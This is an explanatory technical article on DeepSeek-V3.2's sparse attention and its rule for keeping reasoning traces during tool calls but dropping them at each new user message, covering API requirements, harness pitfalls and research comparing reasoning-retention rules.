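# DeepSeek-V3.2: reasoning during tool use and the synthetic tasks behind it

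## What DeepSeek-V3.2 is and the terms needed to follow it

DeepSeek-V3.2 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 1 December 2025. DeepSeek built it to work as an agent, meaning that it receives a task, calls outside programs such as a search engine or a command line, reads the results, and continues until it has an answer. It keeps its written reasoning while it calls those programs and discards it when the user sends a new message. Its training included about 85,000 agent tasks, many of them generated by language models.

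The model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make up the network and run it on their own machines. Willison (2025) recorded in a release-day blog note, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, that DeepSeek released both this model and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a variant for very long reasoning, under the permissive MIT licence.

V3.2 has about 671 billion of those numbers, called parameters, but uses only about 37 billion of them to process any one token (a word or a piece of one). It can do this because it is a "mixture of experts", a network that contains many parallel blocks and sends each token through only a few. Both figures come from DeepSeek's size table for V3.1, an earlier model. They also apply to V3.2 because, according to the technical report, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), its architecture differs from that of the last version of V3.1 only in the attention mechanism,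 which is explained later in this section. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek unveils new, low-cost V4 AI models* also gives 671 billion for V3.2. Willison gives a slightly higher figure for the downloadable files, 685 billion parameters and 690GB.

The context window, the largest amount of text the model can read at once, is 128K tokens. The instructions, the conversation, the results of every program the model has called, and the model's own reasoning must all fit inside it.

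### One turn, step by step

DeepSeek's developer guide, *Thinking Mode*, includes a short example with nearly all the parts. The example uses a later model, V4-Pro, but V3.2 handles a single question and answer the same way.

A developer gives the model descriptions of two functions, one that returns today's date and one that returns the weather for a given city and date. The user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model first writes a note to itself that it needs the date before it can look up a forecast, then requests the date function. The software around the model runs the function and returns 19 April 2026. The model writes a second note, working out that tomorrow is 20 April, and requests the weather for Hangzhou on that day. The software returns "cloudy, 7 to 13°C". After one more brief note, the model writes the forecast for the user.

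The reasoning trace is the notes a model writes to itself before it acts or answers. DeepSeek's API (the interface through which other programs use the model) returns the trace separately from the answer, in a field called reasoning_content. DeepSeek calls writing this trace "thinking". The model writes a trace in thinking mode and acts or answers without one in non-thinking mode.

A tool call is a structured request to run a function. A turn is one user message and everything the model and its tools do until the next user message. The Hangzhou question, three stretches of reasoning, two tool calls, two results and the final answer make up one turn. A second turn begins when the user asks about Guangzhou.

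The model reads all this as one long text in which every message has a role, a label for its origin. The system role marks the developer's instructions, the user role marks the person's messages, the assistant role marks the model's own output, and the tool role marks tool results. The roles matter in V3.2 because a new message with the user role triggers the removal of earlier reasoning.

The model cannot run functions itself, so it relies on a harness, the software that passes it messages, runs its tool calls and returns the results. The harness in DeepSeek's example is a short loop that sends the conversation to the model, runs any functions the reply requests, appends the results, and repeats until a reply contains no tool call. Anthropic's coding product Claude Code is a much more elaborate harness, which DeepSeek used for some of its tests of V3.2.

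In training, an environment is the set of tools, data and rules within which the model carries out a task. For the weather question, it would be the two functions and the weather records behind them. (The guide's weather function is a dummy with no records behind it, and it gives every city, including Guangzhou, the same forecast of 7 to 13°C.) A verifier is a program or model that checks whether a submitted result is correct. Here, a few lines of code could compare the temperatures in the answer with those on record.

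In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times, a verifier scores the attempts, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Raschka, in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, gives mathematics and code as the typical subjects, because a program can check the answers, and adds that the method extends beyond them. Much of the work on V3.2 went into extending the method to agents, for which DeepSeek needed many tasks with checkable results.

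### From R1 to V3.2

The line begins with DeepSeek-R1, a dedicated reasoning model released on 20 January 2025. R1 had the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3, a general model from the previous month, and got its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In August 2025 DeepSeek moved to a hybrid model, V3.1, in which the user can switch reasoning on or off. It released a small refinement, V3.1-Terminus, on 22 September.

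V3.2-Exp ("Exp" for experimental) came a week later and added the new attention mechanism to V3.1-Terminus. Raschka guessed at the time that DeepSeek released it to get other people's software ready for a bigger release, since the mechanism needs custom code. V3.2 followed two months later with the same architecture as V3.2-Exp but different training.

In the announcement, DeepSeek (2025) described V3.2 as "our first model to integrate thinking directly into tool-use". This was a first only for DeepSeek, as other companies already had open models that could do this. The technical report compares V3.2 with two of them, Kimi K2 Thinking from Moonshot AI and M2 from MiniMax. For DeepSeek's customers, the change meant that thinking mode accepted tool calls for the first time, according to *DeepSeek官方文档阅读笔记*, a developer's notes on the documentation from the day of release.

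DeepSeek's training data had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, but not of the two together, so DeepSeek had to get the model to combine them. V3.2 still allows tool calls in non-thinking mode.

### What DeepSeek thought was wrong with open models

DeepSeek's researchers begin the technical report by observing that open models were improving in 2025, but closed ones were improving faster, and the gap on complex tasks seemed to be growing. They attribute this to three weaknesses in open models, and V3.2 is their attempt to fix all three in one model.

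One problem is that most open models used standard attention, which requires far more computation as the text gets longer. The researchers believed this made it harder to serve these models to users and to train them further.

Another problem is too little computing power for post-training. Pre-training is the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. Post-training is everything afterwards, including reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2 was more than 10% of the cost of pre-training. DeepSeek gives no figures for other laboratories alongside this diagnosis, so it is hard to know how unusual that share was, and the figure is best read as an account of DeepSeek's own priorities.

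The last weakness is that open models did poorly as agents in unfamiliar settings, both in generalizing to new tools and in following instructions. The report's benchmark table offers some support for this. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 94.5% and OpenAI's GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) scored 94.6%. Their scores were also fairly close on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing real software faults, at 71.3% and 74.9%. But on Tool-Decathlon, which tests work with many different tools, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 17.6% and MiniMax M2 16.0%, compared with 29.0% for GPT-5 and 38.6% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

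The two open models nearly kept up on well-known types of task but fell far behind where the tools were varied. This fits the diagnosis fairly well, though two models are a small sample. To address the gap, DeepSeek produced training tasks in bulk, across more than 1,800 environments.

### Sparse attention

Attention is the step in which a language model, while processing one token, weighs the tokens before it and draws information from them. In the standard form every token attends to every earlier token, so the work grows with the square of the length, and a text twice as long needs about four times as many comparisons. DeepSeek Sparse Attention puts a cheap selection step in front. A small component called the lightning indexer gives each earlier token *s* a score for its relevance to the current token *t*:

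$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{j} w_{t,j}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(q_{t,j} \cdot k_s)$$

Here *q* is a list of numbers that the indexer computes from the current token, and *k* is a list that it computes from the earlier token. Their product is large when the two match. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and the sum runs over the indexer's "heads", each with its own weight *w*. The model then keeps the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest scores and applies full attention only to those. At the end of a full 128K window, it keeps one token in 64.

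Raschka compares this with sliding-window attention, an older way to reduce computation in which a model attends only to the most recent text. The indexer can instead select tokens from the very beginning if they score well. It still has to score every earlier token, so the saving in computation is not quite as large as the ratio implies. But each comparison takes little computation, because the indexer has few heads and uses low-precision numbers.

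DeepSeek added the mechanism to an already trained model. The engineers first trained the indexer for 1,000 steps to match the pattern of full attention, keeping the rest of the network frozen. They then trained the whole model for another 15,000 steps, on about 944 billion tokens, to work with only the selected tokens.

A model that skips most of its text might miss things. DeepSeek checked for this by comparing V3.2-Exp with V3.1-Terminus, a fairly clean comparison because the two had the same kind of post-training and differed mainly in attention. The company found no substantial loss of performance on its benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of competing models, the two had closely matched ratings on 10 November 2025. On AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents, V3.2-Exp scored four points higher. These results make a serious general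 loss of performance unlikely, though none of the tests involves an agent making hundreds of tool calls.

Agents gain more from sparse attention than chatbots do. An ordinary chat may stay short, but an agent's context grows with every tool call because each web page, error log or file it opens stays in the text the model reads from then on. V3.2 also keeps its reasoning there for the length of a turn. Training involves long contexts too, since every attempt at an agent task is a long conversation, and DeepSeek used sparse attention throughout post-training.

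As a result, DeepSeek (2025) cut its API prices by more than half with the release of V3.2-Exp. Long contexts were still expensive. When it introduced a newer model in September 2026, DeepSeek (2026) said that charges for cached text, which the servers have processed in an earlier request, often make up a large share of the cost of running agents.

### Later models

V3.2 was DeepSeek's main model for less than five months. On 24 April 2026, DeepSeek (2026) released a preview of V4 in two sizes, Pro and Flash, with a context window of one million tokens. V4 still uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention and adds a method that compresses the stored text. By then, the two API names developers had used for V3.2 pointed to V4-Flash. V3.2's weights are open, so anyone who has them can still run it.

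DeepSeek released the finished V4-Pro on 13 August 2026 and said it had much better agent abilities, according to Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026). V4.1-Flash, the first model of a new architecture, followed on 10 September. DeepSeek updated it on 17 October as V4.1-Flash-1017, which the company says finishes tasks faster and with shorter outputs, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026). DeepSeek's list of releases, which runs to 13 November 2026, shows no newer model.

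## When the model keeps its reasoning and when it drops it

According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the model keeps its reasoning traces as long as the only new messages come from tools. When a new user message arrives, it drops all earlier traces from the text it reads. Tool calls and their results stay in both cases.

The rule matters because a language model retains nothing between requests. It works only from the conversation, which the harness resends each time. If a reasoning trace is missing from that text, the model has to redo the reasoning.

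DeepSeek-R1 had a stricter rule that kept a reasoning trace for only one round of messages. DeepSeek explained in its pre-V3.2 guide to the reasoning API that the next round's context includes the earlier answers but not the reasoning behind them. Dropping the reasoning does little harm in a chat, where each round usually brings a new question. The API did not support function calls in reasoning mode at the time, so the rule did not affect tool results.

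But a tool result is also a new message, so under R1's rule its arrival removes the reasoning that led to the call. DeepSeek's researchers found that when they used this rule with tools, the model reasoned through the entire problem again for each later call. They call the waste of tokens significant but give no figure for it.

In a chat without tools, the two rules have the same effect because the next message always comes from the user. They differ only within a turn that contains tool calls. The researchers do not explain why V3.2 still drops its reasoning at a new user message. The most likely reason is limited space, since traces can be long and the 128K context window must also hold everything else.

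### A conversation with three tool calls

Suppose a user asks whether Hangzhou or Guangzhou will be warmer tomorrow, and the model has the date and weather functions from DeepSeek's example. The model makes three calls, one at a time, and answers. The user then asks what to wear in the warmer city. The harness sends five requests in all, and each one includes the developer's instructions and the function descriptions.

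| Request | Newest message | What V3.2 reads | What V3.2 writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First question | First question | Trace A, call for the date |
| 2 | The date | First question, trace A, date call and result | Trace B, call for Hangzhou's weather |
| 3 | Hangzhou's weather | All of the above, trace B, Hangzhou call and result | Trace C, call for Guangzhou's weather |
| 4 | Guangzhou's weather | All of the above, trace C, Guangzhou call and result | Trace D, first answer |
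| 5 | Second question | First question, three calls and results, first answer, second question | Trace E, second answer |

Under R1's rule, request 4 would contain the question and the three calls with their results, but no reasoning traces. The model would have to reconstruct its plan from the calls and results alone. This is easy when the task involves two weather forecasts, but much harder after forty steps of debugging.

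At request 5, V3.2 has lost traces A to D but still has both forecasts, so it can give advice without calling a function again. The release-day sample output in *DeepSeek官方文档阅读笔记* shows this happening. The model gets a second question about clothing and recommends layers and a light jacket, based on the forecast of 7 to 13°C that it had already fetched. (The code printed beside that output has the user repeat the weather question instead, so the two seem to come from slightly different scripts.)

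Baidu's *交错思考* ("Interleaved Thinking"), a guide to using V3.2 on Baidu's cloud service, includes the model's output when the question is repeated. The model found the date and the forecast in the record, reasoned that fetching the weather again would be redundant, and gave the same answer. It also wrote in its trace that its earlier answer had used the English word "tomorrow", although that answer was entirely in Chinese. These are single runs of a toy example, but they show the model working from the tool record without the old traces.

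When the user sends a new message, the model loses any conclusion that it wrote only in its reasoning trace. If a coding agent reads four files, it might decide in its trace that three of them have nothing to do with the fault. If the user then types "carry on", the model still has the contents of all four files but not its decision about them, and it may go through them again. Even a message this short has the same effect as a new assignment. The model keeps text that it writes in the ordinary content field, next to a tool call, so it would still have a note there that the fault was in the fourth file.

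### What starting again would cost

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a task takes ten reasoning steps and that thinking the problem through from the beginning takes 4,000 tokens. If the model starts again at every step, it writes 10 × 4,000 = 40,000 tokens of reasoning. If it can read its earlier traces, the first step still takes 4,000 tokens, but the other nine might need only 300 each to deal with the latest result. That makes 4,000 + 9 × 300 = 6,700 tokens, about a sixth as many.

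By the end of this imaginary task, the kept traces take up 6,700 tokens, or about 5% of the context window. The model also has to process the earlier traces again at each later request, which adds 46,800 input tokens over the nine requests after the first. But the server has cached most of these tokens from the previous request, and cached input costs far less per token than new output.

The illustration probably overstates the benefit of V3.2's rule. Under R1's rule, the model would still have its earlier calls and their results in context, so it might not need the full 4,000 tokens every time. How much it would repeat depends on the task.

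### What a developer has to send back

Before V3.2, DeepSeek's API returned error 400, the standard code for a faulty request, if a developer sent the reasoning_content field back. The API now returns the same error if the developer leaves the field out in the middle of a turn.

Baidu's guide, dated 23 January 2026, describes the procedure with code nearly the same as DeepSeek's release-day example. After each request, the harness appends the model's entire reply to the list of messages, then adds each tool result as a tool message with the ID of its call. Appending the entire reply matters because it holds the text, the tool calls and reasoning_content together. A developer who copies only the text and the tool calls into a new message loses the reasoning.

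When the user writes again, a function clears reasoning_content from every message, and the loop starts over. According to a comment in the code, clearing it saves network bandwidth.

In a program like this, the turn boundary is easy to find because it is where the program adds the user's message. A harness that saves conversations and reloads them later has to search backwards for the last message with the user role. It then has to send every reasoning trace after that message back to the API, but it can drop the earlier ones.

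SiliconFlow, which also hosts V3.2, sets a stricter requirement in *Interleaved Thinking*. Developers must return the reasoning field exactly as they received it, including the reasoning before the first tool call, between calls, and after tool results. A harness that shortens or tidies the traces to save space would break this requirement.

Developers should also check which model a guide describes, because DeepSeek's current guide, *思考模式* ("Thinking Mode"), covers newer models. When a request offers tools, those models keep the reasoning from earlier turns too.

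### Client libraries that lose the field

Many developers let a library handle the messages rather than write such a loop themselves. Some of these libraries did not return reasoning_content.

LangChain is a popular toolkit for building applications on language models. In *Missing `reasoning_content` field*, a thread on its forum, a user asked the model for the sum of 235,324 and 432,432. The model wrote a short trace in Portuguese and requested a call to an addition function. The next request failed with error 400 because the model's earlier message had no `reasoning_content` field.

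LangChain had received the trace and stored it in additional_kwargs, the message's field for extra data. Its DeepSeek connector relied on code written for OpenAI's interface, and that code didn't move the trace back to where DeepSeek's API expects it. According to the thread, users had no apparent way to fix this without modifying the connector's code.

A second thread, *Issues with the Usage of Thinking Patterns*, compares the intended request with the one LangChain sent. The user had asked about a Xiaomi phone, and the model had responded with a reasoning trace and a web search. LangChain's request omits the trace but is otherwise identical.

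Users of Make, a service for automating office tasks, had similar trouble. In *[Issue] DeepSeek R1 (Reasoner) compatibility with native AI Agent Module*, a user reports error 400 over the missing field with the model name deepseek-reasoner, but no problem with deepseek-chat, which runs without reasoning by default. The error must have come from a later model under the same name, not from R1 as the user assumed, because R1's API rejected requests that contained the field. After V3.2's release, deepseek-reasoner was one of the two ways to switch on its thinking mode.

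We can't tell from these posts how common the fault was. In the first LangChain thread and the Make post, the error message at least indicated the cause. A library can also make the opposite mistake and resend traces from earlier turns. The old API would have rejected such a request, but with V3.2 this does little harm, since Baidu says its API ignores the old traces.

### How the messages become text

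People who run V3.2 on their own machines have to apply the retention rule themselves. The model reads one long text, so a program has to turn the list of messages into that text and decide which traces to include. Open models often come with a template for this in the standard Jinja format, which hosting software can apply automatically. V3.2 has none, as NVIDIA notes on its model page, *DeepSeek-V3.2*. Instead, DeepSeek published a Python script with the weights, along with sample conversations and the text the script should produce from them.

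vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, has its own version of the script. It puts one marker before each user message and another after it, to show where the model's reply begins. In thinking mode it then adds a marker that opens a reasoning trace, so that the model starts by reasoning. In non-thinking mode it adds the marker that closes a trace, and the model goes straight to its answer or tool call.

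The script also puts the closing marker after every earlier user message, so the model's past turns look as if they were written without thinking. In an example from the model card, *DeepSeek-V3.2*, a user says hello, the model greets the user after a short trace, and the user asks what 1 + 1 is. The encoded text contains the greeting but not the trace.

The system message lists the available functions, describes each in JSON (a standard notation for structured data), and explains how to call them. To call a function, the model writes a block of tags similar to those in a web page. The block gives the function's name and then each parameter in its own tag, with a label that marks whether the value is a string. The model writes strings exactly as they are, without adding quotation marks or escape characters, and uses JSON for numbers, lists and other values. Writing strings this way probably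 helps most when the parameter is a long piece of program code, which contains many characters that the model would have to escape in JSON.

If the model makes several tool calls in one reply, the script collects all the results in one block and opens a new reasoning trace only after the last result. The system message also tells the model to "strongly consider" reasoning after it gets results.

Reasoning and tool calls strictly alternate in this format. The model has to close its reasoning trace before it calls a tool. If it starts a call inside an open trace, vLLM's code for reading the output stops with an error.

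The script treats the last message with the role user or developer as the turn boundary. It writes out the reasoning traces that come after this message and leaves out the earlier ones. The developer role is new in V3.2. According to NVIDIA, it is only for search agents, and DeepSeek's own API does not accept it.

The drop_thinking switch is on by default. In vLLM's version, turning it off does not keep the traces from earlier turns. The switch controls a first pass through the messages, which deletes old traces, but the later step that writes the text skips any trace before the boundary, whether or not the first pass deleted it. For the same reason, although vLLM turns the switch on only when the newest message comes from the user, this does not affect which traces reach the model.

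A developer who wants V3.2 to keep its reasoning across turns would have to make a small edit to the script. Fireworks AI, which trains and hosts models for customers, calls dropping reasoning traces at the next user message "interleaved" and keeping them "preserved". It advises customers to run a model they have trained the way they trained it. If that advice also applies to V3.2, keeping old traces could make the model do worse, because it learned to work without them.

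vLLM's script also accepts something that DeepSeek's API rejects. If a message with a tool call arrives without its trace, the script writes an empty trace and continues. The LangChain fault would therefore produce no error from the script. The agent would carry on without its earlier reasoning, and the developer might notice only that it was slow or repeated itself.

### Tool results sent as user messages

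The turn boundary depends on a message's role, not on who wrote it, so a harness can trigger it by accident. Some harnesses don't use structured tool calls. Instead, the model writes a command as ordinary text, and the harness extracts it, runs it and sends back the output as a user message. This method is convenient because it works with models that have no tool-call format.

V3.2 treats each of those messages as the start of a new turn. In the weather example, requests 2, 3 and 4 would arrive without reasoning traces, so R1's rule would in effect apply again. The developer would see no error, because every request would be valid.

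DeepSeek's researchers name two harnesses that work like this. Roo Code is a coding assistant that runs inside a code editor, and Terminus is the harness that comes with Terminal Bench, a test of command-line work. They say such harnesses may not get the full benefit of the retained reasoning, and they recommend non-thinking mode for them. They don't explain why, but the reason is fairly clear. In thinking mode the model would use tokens on a reasoning trace at every step and lose it at the next, while anything it writes in non-thinking mode is ordinary text, which is kept.

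Because of this problem, DeepSeek's researchers could not use thinking mode with Terminus, so they used Claude Code to get their main Terminal Bench score. In two other tests of tool use, MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark, they deliberately gave tool results the tool role.

The choice of harness may matter less on some tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software faults, V3.2 scored between 72% and 74% in additional runs that included Claude Code, Roo Code and non-thinking mode. The researchers do not say which mode they used with Roo Code. If they followed their own advice and turned thinking off, the result is weak evidence about the harm from losing reasoning traces at each step.

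A harness can run into the same problem even if it handles tool calls correctly. Some harnesses add messages during a task, such as a reminder of the time left or a warning that a file has changed. If such a message has the user role, it clears the traces just as a real question from the user would.

To fix a harness like Terminus, developers would have to make it describe its commands to the model as functions and read the calls in V3.2's format. Changing the label on its results from user to tool isn't enough, because vLLM's script stops with an error if a tool result doesn't match a structured call in the model's previous message.

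## Evidence on keeping reasoning, and why V4 changed the rule

V3.2's rule combines two separate choices, keeping the model's reasoning between tool calls and discarding it after the user writes again. The V3.2 report gives no measurements of how the rule affects token use or task completion. The existing measurements come from other models.

### Between tool calls

In *DeepTool*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter, using training examples that DeepSeek-V3.2 helped to generate. Within one turn, the model reasons, writes code, reads the output and reasons again until it has an answer. The researchers then compared a version that could read its earlier reasoning traces with one that could read only the tool outputs.

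Keeping the traces improved the score on all seven benchmarks. On AIME 2025, it rose from 25.8% to 30.0%. Both scores average eight attempts at each of 30 problems, so the number of correct answers rose from 62 to 72 out of 240. This gain alone could be luck, but luck is less likely to explain gains on all seven benchmarks.

He and colleagues do not name the checkpoint behind this comparison, but it was probably Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning, since the 30.0% matches their result for that model. A bigger problem is that all the training they describe included the earlier traces, and they mention no version trained without them. The model tested without its traces was therefore also given a kind of conversation absent from its training, which may explain some of the drop. A model trained under the stricter rule might have shown a smaller drop.

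MiniMax ran a similar test on M2, one of the open models that DeepSeek compared with V3.2. In MiniMax's *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the researchers say they removed the earlier thinking before each call to the model, and that keeping it was consistently better, especially in deep search and software engineering. They give no figures. But the company had published some in a blog post on 3 November 2025, in which MiniMax (2025) listed five benchmarks:

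| Benchmark | Type of task | Reasoning kept | Reasoning dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ² | Customer service with a simulated user | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | Questions that need several tools | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | Other agent tasks | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software faults | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

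Software repair gained the least of the five, which fits poorly with the later statement that software engineering benefited a lot. The small gain is consistent with V3.2's own results on SWE-bench Verified, which barely changed between harnesses and modes. One likely reason is that a coding agent can recover much of its progress from the files it has changed, while a search agent may have recorded its reasons for rejecting a lead only in its trace.

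The 23 points on τ² probably mix the two questions, because the simulated customer keeps sending new messages during the task, so removing all earlier thinking also removes thinking from earlier turns. M2 has the same limitation as DeepTool, because MiniMax trained it on examples that contain the reasoning between actions.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) found a much smaller benefit in *Computation, Not Memory*. Their agent has to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching any locked file. Occasionally, a background job flips the lock on one file and announces which one, but not whether it is now locked. The agent has to work that out from the history, which always stays in its context.

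When Qwen3-8B acted without reasoning, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete a file broke the lock rule. When it reasoned before each command, the rate fell to between 1.4% and 2.3%, whether or not it could read its earlier reasoning. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate by only 0.5 percentage points, which could be chance. These episodes had at most eight commands. In episodes of sixteen, keeping the earlier reasoning lowered the rate from 4.6% to 1.7%.

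So most of the benefit in this task came from fresh reasoning at each step, and old reasoning started to matter as the task got longer. The task also favours an agent without old traces, since it can always recompute the locks from the record. The case for keeping reasoning between tool calls is fairly good for long tasks, and strongest where the model's conclusions appear nowhere else. How much V3.2 gains is still unknown.

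### V4's new rule

With the V4 preview in April 2026, DeepSeek changed the rule for conversations with tools so that the model keeps all its reasoning, even after new user messages. In ordinary chat, V4 still drops earlier reasoning when the user sends a new message.

*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) calls V3.2's rule effective but says it still wasted tokens in complex agent work, because each new user message cleared the accumulated reasoning and the model had to rebuild its understanding of the problem from scratch. For example, a coding agent that had read four files would lose its reasoning about them when the user wrote "carry on". For chat, the paper says that old traces bring limited benefit and that dropping them keeps the context short.

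*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a release-day article by Hugging Face, which hosts the model files, says V3.2's rule was fine for an agent that handles a single user message. V4's change helps only when the user sends another message after the agent has called tools.

DeepSeek's researchers say that V4's context window of one million tokens made the change possible. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning in each turn. After eight turns, its reasoning takes up 80,000 tokens, which is well over half of V3.2's window but only 8% of V4's. DeepSeek also estimates that at one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the memory for stored text that V3.2 would need.

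DeepSeek explains the change but gives no measurement of its effect. Comparing the scores of V3.2 and V4 would not isolate that effect, because the models also differ in size, architecture and training.

According to DeepSeek's guide as of August 2026, if V4 calls a tool in a turn, the developer must return that turn's reasoning_content in every later request, including those after new user messages. If the field is missing, the API returns error 400. DeepSeek's release-day code for V3.2 cleared the field whenever the user wrote again, so using that code with V4 would now cause an error.

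The guide is less clear about a turn in which the developer offered tools but the model called none. One passage allows the developer to leave out that turn's reasoning, while another requires all reasoning to be sent whenever a request offers tools. Sending all of it is the safe choice, since the API ignores any reasoning it does not need.

DeepSeek's researchers warn that harnesses that send tool results as user messages may not benefit from V4's rule either. They still recommend running the model without thinking with these harnesses.

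### Tests of reasoning from earlier turns

*Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly the difference between V3.2's rule and V4's, though on other models. It used tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), in which a user makes a series of requests over two to eight turns and the model carries them out by calling functions. In one condition the model kept all its reasoning, as V4 does. In another it kept only the current turn's reasoning, as V3.2 does. Tool calls and results stayed in both, and the benchmark's own program checked the outcome.

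The eight models have between 8 and 32 billion parameters. The table gives the share of tasks each one completed, with differences calculated before rounding:

| Model | Earlier reasoning kept | Earlier reasoning dropped | Effect of keeping, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% | +51.3 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% | +16.5 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% | +1.3 |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% | −0.1 |
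| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% | −3.1 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% | −3.9 |

Keeping old reasoning made a difference of about three points or less for five of the eight models. Two models depended heavily on it, and one of them went from completing half the tasks to almost none without it. Size does not explain the variation, since the effect ranged from −0.2 to +51.3 points among the three models with 32 billion parameters. When the researchers deleted different amounts of Qwen3-32B's old reasoning, from none to all of it, its success rate stayed between 53.0% and 56.5% on a smaller set of tasks.

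Training is a more likely explanation, although Li and colleagues did not test it. According to Mouseli and Moayedi, Qwen3's standard template removes earlier reasoning by default, and none of the three Qwen3 models did worse without it. R1-Distill-14B was trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which also worked without its old traces. R1-Distill-14B did slightly better without its own, but it completed so few tasks either way that this is weak support. If training is the reason, V3.2 may lose little under its own rule, and V4 may lose more if a harness drops its traces, but Li and colleagues tested neither model.

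Dropping old reasoning can also add tool calls without changing the success rate, so a benchmark that counts only completed tasks would not measure the extra work. Qwen3-8B finished one task in 6 tool calls with its old reasoning and needed 410 without it. In another task, dropping the reasoning added only one call. The first case is an extreme example of the waste that DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

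Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, also used BFCL but got a different result for Qwen3-8B. Keeping earlier reasoning improved the scores of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B by about 3–5%. The two results may be compatible, because Liu and colleagues count every model response as a turn, even without a preceding user message, so their test probably removed reasoning between tool calls as well. They also found that the random seed alone could shift scores on these tasks by up to about 3%, so a gain of this size is not strong evidence.

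Some evidence supports DeepSeek's decision to continue dropping the reasoning traces in ordinary chat. In *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models hold conversations with a goal, such as comforting someone, raising a donation or haggling over a price. When Qwen3.8-Flash kept its reasoning across user messages, its average results were slightly worse in three of four settings and better only in price negotiation, where the buyer's margin rose from 0.51 to 0.57 on the benchmark's scale.

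The researchers then ran the same conversations as tool use, with the model speaking by calling a function and receiving the other person's reply as a tool result. This improved the main result in all four settings for both Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The models also wrote 42% to 81.5% fewer reasoning tokens per decision than in an ordinary conversation without old traces.

The tool format must have contributed a good deal to that saving, because when Qwen kept its reasoning in an ordinary conversation, it wrote shorter traces in two settings and longer ones in the other two. The researchers could not separate the effect of the tool format from that of the kept reasoning for V4-Flash, because it keeps old reasoning only in conversations with tools. The same trick, which is the reverse of the problem with Terminus, should make V3.2 keep its traces too, since without new user messages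 the whole conversation is a single turn.

### What speaks for dropping old reasoning

The simplest argument for discarding reasoning is that it takes up space. Liu and colleagues note that reasoning can take up most of the context in a long interaction, and once the window is full, something has to be removed. A larger window postpones the problem, but an agent that works for days could fill V4's window too.

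Deleting text from the middle of a conversation leaves fewer tokens to process, but the deletion itself also adds computation.

A server stores intermediate results for each token in a conversation so that it can reuse them at the next request. Each token's results depend on all the tokens before it. MiniMax's researchers use this property to speed up training. They process the text shared at the start of several training examples once, then continue separately for each example. This gives exactly the same results as processing each example in full, and can make training up to 40 times faster. The sharing has to stop at the first difference, because every later token follows different text.

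Deleting a reasoning trace creates such a difference. In the weather conversation with three tool calls, the first trace comes right after the user's first question. When the user writes again and V3.2 drops that trace, the server can reuse only its work on the developer's instructions, the function descriptions and the question. It has to process the three calls and their results again, even though their text hasn't changed. Under V4's rule, the new request starts with the entire old conversation, so the server can reuse its work on all of it.

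In an invented example, a turn leaves 60,000 tokens of tool calls and results and 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new one. If the reasoning is dropped at the next user message, the model has to process 60,000 tokens at full price. If it is kept, the model reads 70,000 tokens from the cache for the price of 7,000 new ones. The kept reasoning then adds the cost of 1,000 new tokens to each later request, so dropping it saves money only after another 53 requests in the same turn.

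That calculation leaves out any reasoning the model has to redo, which would make dropping earlier reasoning even less efficient. V3.2's rule may therefore be less efficient than V4's for short follow-up questions. It can still be more efficient if the user's message starts a long new task that has little to do with the previous one.

Old reasoning can also be wrong by the time the model reads it again. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this with the short notes their agent had written in its replies. They picked cases where a note correctly described a file as unlocked, then had a background job lock the file. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B tried to move the locked file in 31 of 75 cases when it could read its notes and in 10 when it could not. With both fresh reasoning and the notes, it still tried in 21.

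V3.2 would keep notes like these under its own rule, but a conclusion in an old trace can go out of date in the same way. The risk may be higher after a new user message, since users often write because something has changed. For example, a user might fix a file by hand and ask the agent to continue, while the agent's old trace still describes the fault. In thinking mode, V4 reasons again before it acts, which should reduce the risk but not remove it.

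### Other developers' rules

MiniMax has had a rule like V4's since 2025. It asks developers to send back everything its M2 model has written, including its thinking from earlier rounds. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* attributes many user complaints about performance to harnesses that discard this thinking. MiniMax blames the omission on OpenAI's widely copied Chat Completions interface, which has no standard way to return reasoning. LangChain's DeepSeek connector lost the reasoning field for much the same reason.

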